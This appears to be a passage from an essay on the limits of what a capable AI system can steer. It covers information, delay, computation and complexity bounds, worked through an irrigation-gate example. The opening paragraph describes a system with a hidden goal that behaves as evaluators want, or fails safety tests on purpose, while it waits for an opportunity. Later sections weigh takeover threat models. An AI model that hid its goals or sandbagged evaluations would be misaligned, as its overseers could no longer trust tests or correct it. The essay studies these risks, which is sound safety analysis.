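The hardest case is a capable system that hasn't yet acted on its goal, because all the behavioural measures score what a system did in the situations it met. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system with a different goal could behave as its evaluators want, or fail a safety test on purpose, if that served the goal. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem offers limited help. If everything the system can do about next week has to pass through tomorrow's state of the world, its pursuit of a goal for next week will already show in its effects on tomorrow. But we would see this only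 if we measured the right parts of tomorrow's state and the system was already pursuing the goal. If it is waiting for an opportunity that the test doesn't offer, more runs of the same test won't reveal the goal.

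## Setting a ceiling on what a capable system can steer

A ceiling on what a system can steer holds whatever the system's goal is, so it is useful even when we can't tell whether the system has a hidden one. To find the ceiling for a task, we take each of the system's resources (information, speed of response, means of acting, energy and computation) and work out how well the system could do if only that resource were limited. The lowest of these performance levels is the ceiling. Expressing each limit as a level of performance lets us compare resources measured in different units, such as bits, minutes and joules.

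### A thousand gates

Suppose an irrigation network has 1,000 gates, each with a correct position, open or shut. Wind, animals and passers-by switch each gate at random about once a day, independently of the others. The system must keep the gates in their correct positions 99% of the time.

Leighton and colleagues' formula for a noisy bit gives a minimum of 0.98 × log₂ 99 ≈ 6.5 bits of information a day for each gate, or about 6,500 bits a day for the network.

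The system also has to respond quickly. If it corrects every switch after a delay of τ days, a gate is wrong whenever it has switched an odd number of times in the last τ days. This has probability (1 − e^(−2τ))/2, which reaches 1% at a delay of 14.5 minutes.

A gate that is right 99% of the time goes wrong 0.99 times a day and comes right by chance 0.01 times a day, so the system has to make 980 corrections a day across the network. A gate the system can't move is right only half the time, so it must also be able to move at least 980 of the gates, even if it keeps those right all the time.

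The table compares these requirements with what a poorly equipped system might have.

| Resource | Needed for 99% | Poorly equipped system | Ceiling this sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the gates | 6,500 bits a day | 1,000 bits a day | 78% |
| Delay before a correction | 14.5 minutes | 1 hour | 96% |
| Gates it can move | 980 | 900 | 95% |
| Corrections | 980 a day | 500 a day | 75% |

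This system can't keep the gates right more than 75% of the time, however good its program is. If it could make more corrections, lack of information would limit it to 78%. Two shortages together can also set a lower limit than either would alone. A system with an hour's delay and 900 movable gates, but no other shortage, could reach only 91%. The lowest figure in the table is therefore an upper bound, and actual performance may be lower.

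If the system now has a one-megabit-per-second link to sensors on the gates, the link can carry 86 billion bits a day, 13 million times the minimum. Even a crude scheme in which every sensor reports its gate's position once a minute uses only 1.4 million bits a day. The Landauer limit for 6,500 bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. If a motor uses 100 joules to move a gate, the motors need 98,000 joules a day, an average of just over one watt. The only computation is comparing each gate's position with a list.

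With such a link, the limits that matter are whether the gates have motors and whether the system knows what its commands do. Suppose it has 1,000 unlabelled buttons, each of which switches a different gate. There are 1,000! ways to match buttons to gates, so learning the right one takes log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,500 bits. The system can get these from ten experiments. It gives each button a ten-digit binary number, and in each experiment it presses every button that has a 1 in a particular place. A gate's button has a 1 in the places for which the gate moved and a 0 in the others. If each experiment takes a minute, fewer than one gate on average will move by itself in that time, and repeating the experiments would catch most of the errors this causes.

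Other arrangements are much harder to learn. If a button's effect takes a month to appear, the same ten experiments take ten months unless they can overlap. If a wrong press floods a field, the system may get only one try. The 50-bit password that unlocks a million-bit channel uses almost none of the link's capacity, but a system guessing once a second would need about 18 million years on average to find it.

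### How fast matter can compute

A more powerful computer wouldn't help with the gates, but other tasks require much more computation. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. He counted bits passing through all the channels inside the computer.

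Seth Lloyd, who also worked on the entropy theorem with Touchette, put the idea on firmer ground. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), notes that critics had accused limits like Bremermann's of misreading the uncertainty principle. He starts instead from a theorem of quantum mechanics, that a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a distinguishable one, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer therefore can't perform more than

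2E/πħ operations per second.

A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Memory is also limited by the number of states the computer can be in. Lloyd estimates a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ bits for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. To reach it, the computer would have to convert all its matter into radiation at over 500 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove its errors as heat. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, the power passing through it would be 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

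Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if every atomic nucleus stored one bit and the forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing.

Such a computer would be hard to use for steering because moving information in and out would be slow. Lloyd considers one with 10²³ bits of memory and a connection that carries a trillion bits a second. Moving the full contents of memory through it once would take about 3,000 years (Lloyd gives a rounder figure of 10,000 years for reading and writing). Unless it had many connections, the computer could process information far faster than it could learn about the world or act on it.

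### Delay and the speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R. In a computer 10 cm wide running at Lloyd's limit, each bit could flip billions of times while one message crossed, so distant parts would have to work mostly on their own. A message would take at least 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth.

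The same limit applies between a controller and whatever it controls. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. If the irrigation network were on Mars, a controller on Earth could keep the gates set correctly 99.6% of the time when the planets were closest, but only 97% when they were farthest apart. A more intelligent controller would do no better, because nobody can predict a random switch.

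Delay does far more harm to control when errors grow, as they do on the frictionless pinball table. A controller on the Moon would see the effect of its commands at least 2.6 seconds late, or about 51 bounces, each of which multiplies the error by five. To keep the ball within 5 mm of its path, it would have to locate the ball to within 10⁻³⁸ metres, a distance far smaller than an atom.

In both cases, the remedy is to put a controller next to the table or the gates. A program can often run wherever there is a suitable computer, so the speed of light mainly limits where an AI system can make quick decisions. It can still make long-term plans elsewhere.

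### Hard problems after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

So far we have assumed that the system is told which gates should be open. Suppose it must instead work this out from requirements such as "gate 12 open, or gate 40 shut, or gate 7 open". Deciding whether some arrangement of the gates meets every requirement is a problem called 3-SAT.

Trying every arrangement is infeasible, because a thousand gates have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ arrangements. A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit and testing one arrangement per operation could test every arrangement of at most 193 gates in a year. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the universe, could do the same for at most 309 gates.

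But this limits only one method, and a better one might exist. 3-SAT belongs to a family of tens of thousands of problems, called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for all. "Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists.

Until recently, many arguments about hardness relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. One could then argue that no system, however intelligent, could reliably plan a large network of interacting decisions.

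In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another method, found by an internal Claude model without human input, whose exponent also grows more slowly than n. Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check.

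The refutation has had no practical effect on 3-SAT so far. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before OpenAI's method does anything other than exhaustive search. Even in the paper's best version, the variables and clauses (the individual requirements) must number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. For a thousand gates, the method tries every arrangement.

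The theoretical effect is much larger. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists results that depended on the hypothesis. One was that no method for finding k people in a network who are all friends with one another could do much better than checking every group of k. This result has lost its support, although Fortnow points out that it may still be true. The new method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best method still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

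The argument about planning therefore has to be weaker. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every 3-SAT problem with a thousand variables in a reasonable time, but we can't rule out that one exists.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and resolving it might not show which problems a system can solve in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he expects that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. He notes that a method that is efficient in the technical sense could be too slow ever to use. Even if no efficient method exists, existing programs might still solve the problems people care about.

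Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, including route planning. Hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas a system that steers usually needs a good plan for the case in front of it.

A proof from November 2026 shows how much a computational limit can depend on the exact task. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, can count the ways to assign n workers to n jobs they are able to do. The proof shows, without relying on an unproved assumption, that no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power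 of n. But a manager needs only one workable assignment, which fast methods can find.

Even if P = NP, computation couldn't open every lock. If the password was chosen at random and the lock reports only whether a guess is right, the system has no information to compute the password from.

### Do the ceilings make anyone safer?

Some people find limits like these reassuring, because if the laws of physics bind every system, a superintelligence can't do whatever it likes, and humans may already be close to the limit at many tasks. AI Impacts calls the gap between human skill and the best possible skill "headroom", and gives three games as examples. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, planning several bounces ahead is impossible for anyone.

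AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman concluded that humans aided by specialized AI could compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country.

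AI Impacts doubts this conclusion. The Swedish data could also mean that leaders are selected for other qualities, such as charisma, which leaves less room to select for intelligence. Reaching the best possible performance on long-term goals may take just as much skill, but each increase in intelligence may make less difference. More intelligence would still give some advantage, and people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

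The opposing view is that the ceilings are real but far too high to protect anyone. For computation, the numbers support this. In an informal poll that AI Impacts cites, most neuroscientists thought that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter performs 10⁴⁰ simpler operations a second. Even if each arithmetic operation takes 10,000 of the simpler ones, the kilogram could simulate at least a hundred billion brains at those rates. It would still fall short of the highest estimate AI Impacts lists, which is 10⁴³ operations a second for simulating the random motion of a brain's molecules.

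The ceilings are even less reassuring when levers are available. Suppose the irrigation network has a master control that returns every gate to its right position, wherever it was before. Pressing it once every 29 minutes keeps the gates in the right position 99% of the time. Like the reset code in the guessing game, the control works without any observation. The minimum of 6,500 bits a day therefore no longer applies, because it assumed that each command switches a gate.

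The opposing view is right that we can't rely on physical limits in general for safety. To do so, we would have to show that people have already found most of the patterns and means of influence that a more capable system could use. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science and technology will keep advancing. But more computation doesn't always bring more control. If the gates are already set correctly 99% of the time, even a perfect controller can add only one percentage point, and a system without access to the motors gains no control by computing faster. Removing access, or keeping people from building master controls, probably provides more protection than any law of physics.

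### When other agents push back

The gates switched at random, but people who want them in other positions would switch them deliberately. If these opponents raise the number of switches to 100 a day per gate, still at random times, the information needed rises to 650,000 bits a day, which the link can still carry easily. But the system now has only 9 seconds to correct each switch and must make 98,000 corrections a day, so its motors are likely to limit it long before its sensors do.

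If both sides watch the gates, the outcome depends on how fast each responds. Suppose the system takes a minute on average to correct a gate, and its opponents take ten minutes to undo the correction. The gate is then right for ten minutes out of every eleven, or 91% of the time. If the opponents also respond in a minute, the share falls to 50%. Physical limits on speed don't matter as long as both sides are far from them.

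Opponents can also make patterns disappear. AI Impacts suggests that markets are "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns in prices and respond to them. Once enough traders buy on Monday because prices usually rise on Tuesday, the price rises on Monday instead. A better forecaster may find such patterns sooner, but its own trades help remove them.

In some contests, the weaker side can set a firm limit on how often the stronger side wins. If a guard tosses a coin each night to decide which of two safes holds the money, a thief who can open only one safe finds the money half the time, however intelligent the thief is. This limit applies only while the coin toss stays secret and the rules hold, so a thief who can watch or bribe the guard, or open both safes, isn't bound by it.

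### Which claims the budget can refute

The budget can rule out a claim that names an outcome, a level of performance and the resources available. For example, an AI system cannot keep the thousand gates right 90% of the time on 1,000 bits of information a day, because the ceiling is 78%. Nor can a controller on Earth keep gates on Mars right 99% of the time when the planets are farthest apart. A one-kilogram computer also cannot find a 256-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, because the full search would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ years at Lloyd's limit, with one key per operation.

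Each refutation depends on its assumptions. The gates might have a master control, there might be a second controller on Mars, or the system might steal the key instead of guessing it. If a system performs above its ceiling, an investigator should therefore look for a lever or an unrecorded source of information before doubting the measurements.

The budget of bits and joules can't refute a vague claim, such as that an AI system could take control of a company, because it doesn't show whether the system could get the company's passwords, move money from its accounts or control managers who can give orders. The budget also can't show that a planning task is impossible just because the task is NP-complete, or that a system would choose to do something within its power.

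A claim that fits within the budget may still be false, and even a true one may be weak evidence of the system's intelligence. A program of a few lines could keep all 1,000 gates in the correct positions 99% of the time if it had the link, the motors and the list of those positions.
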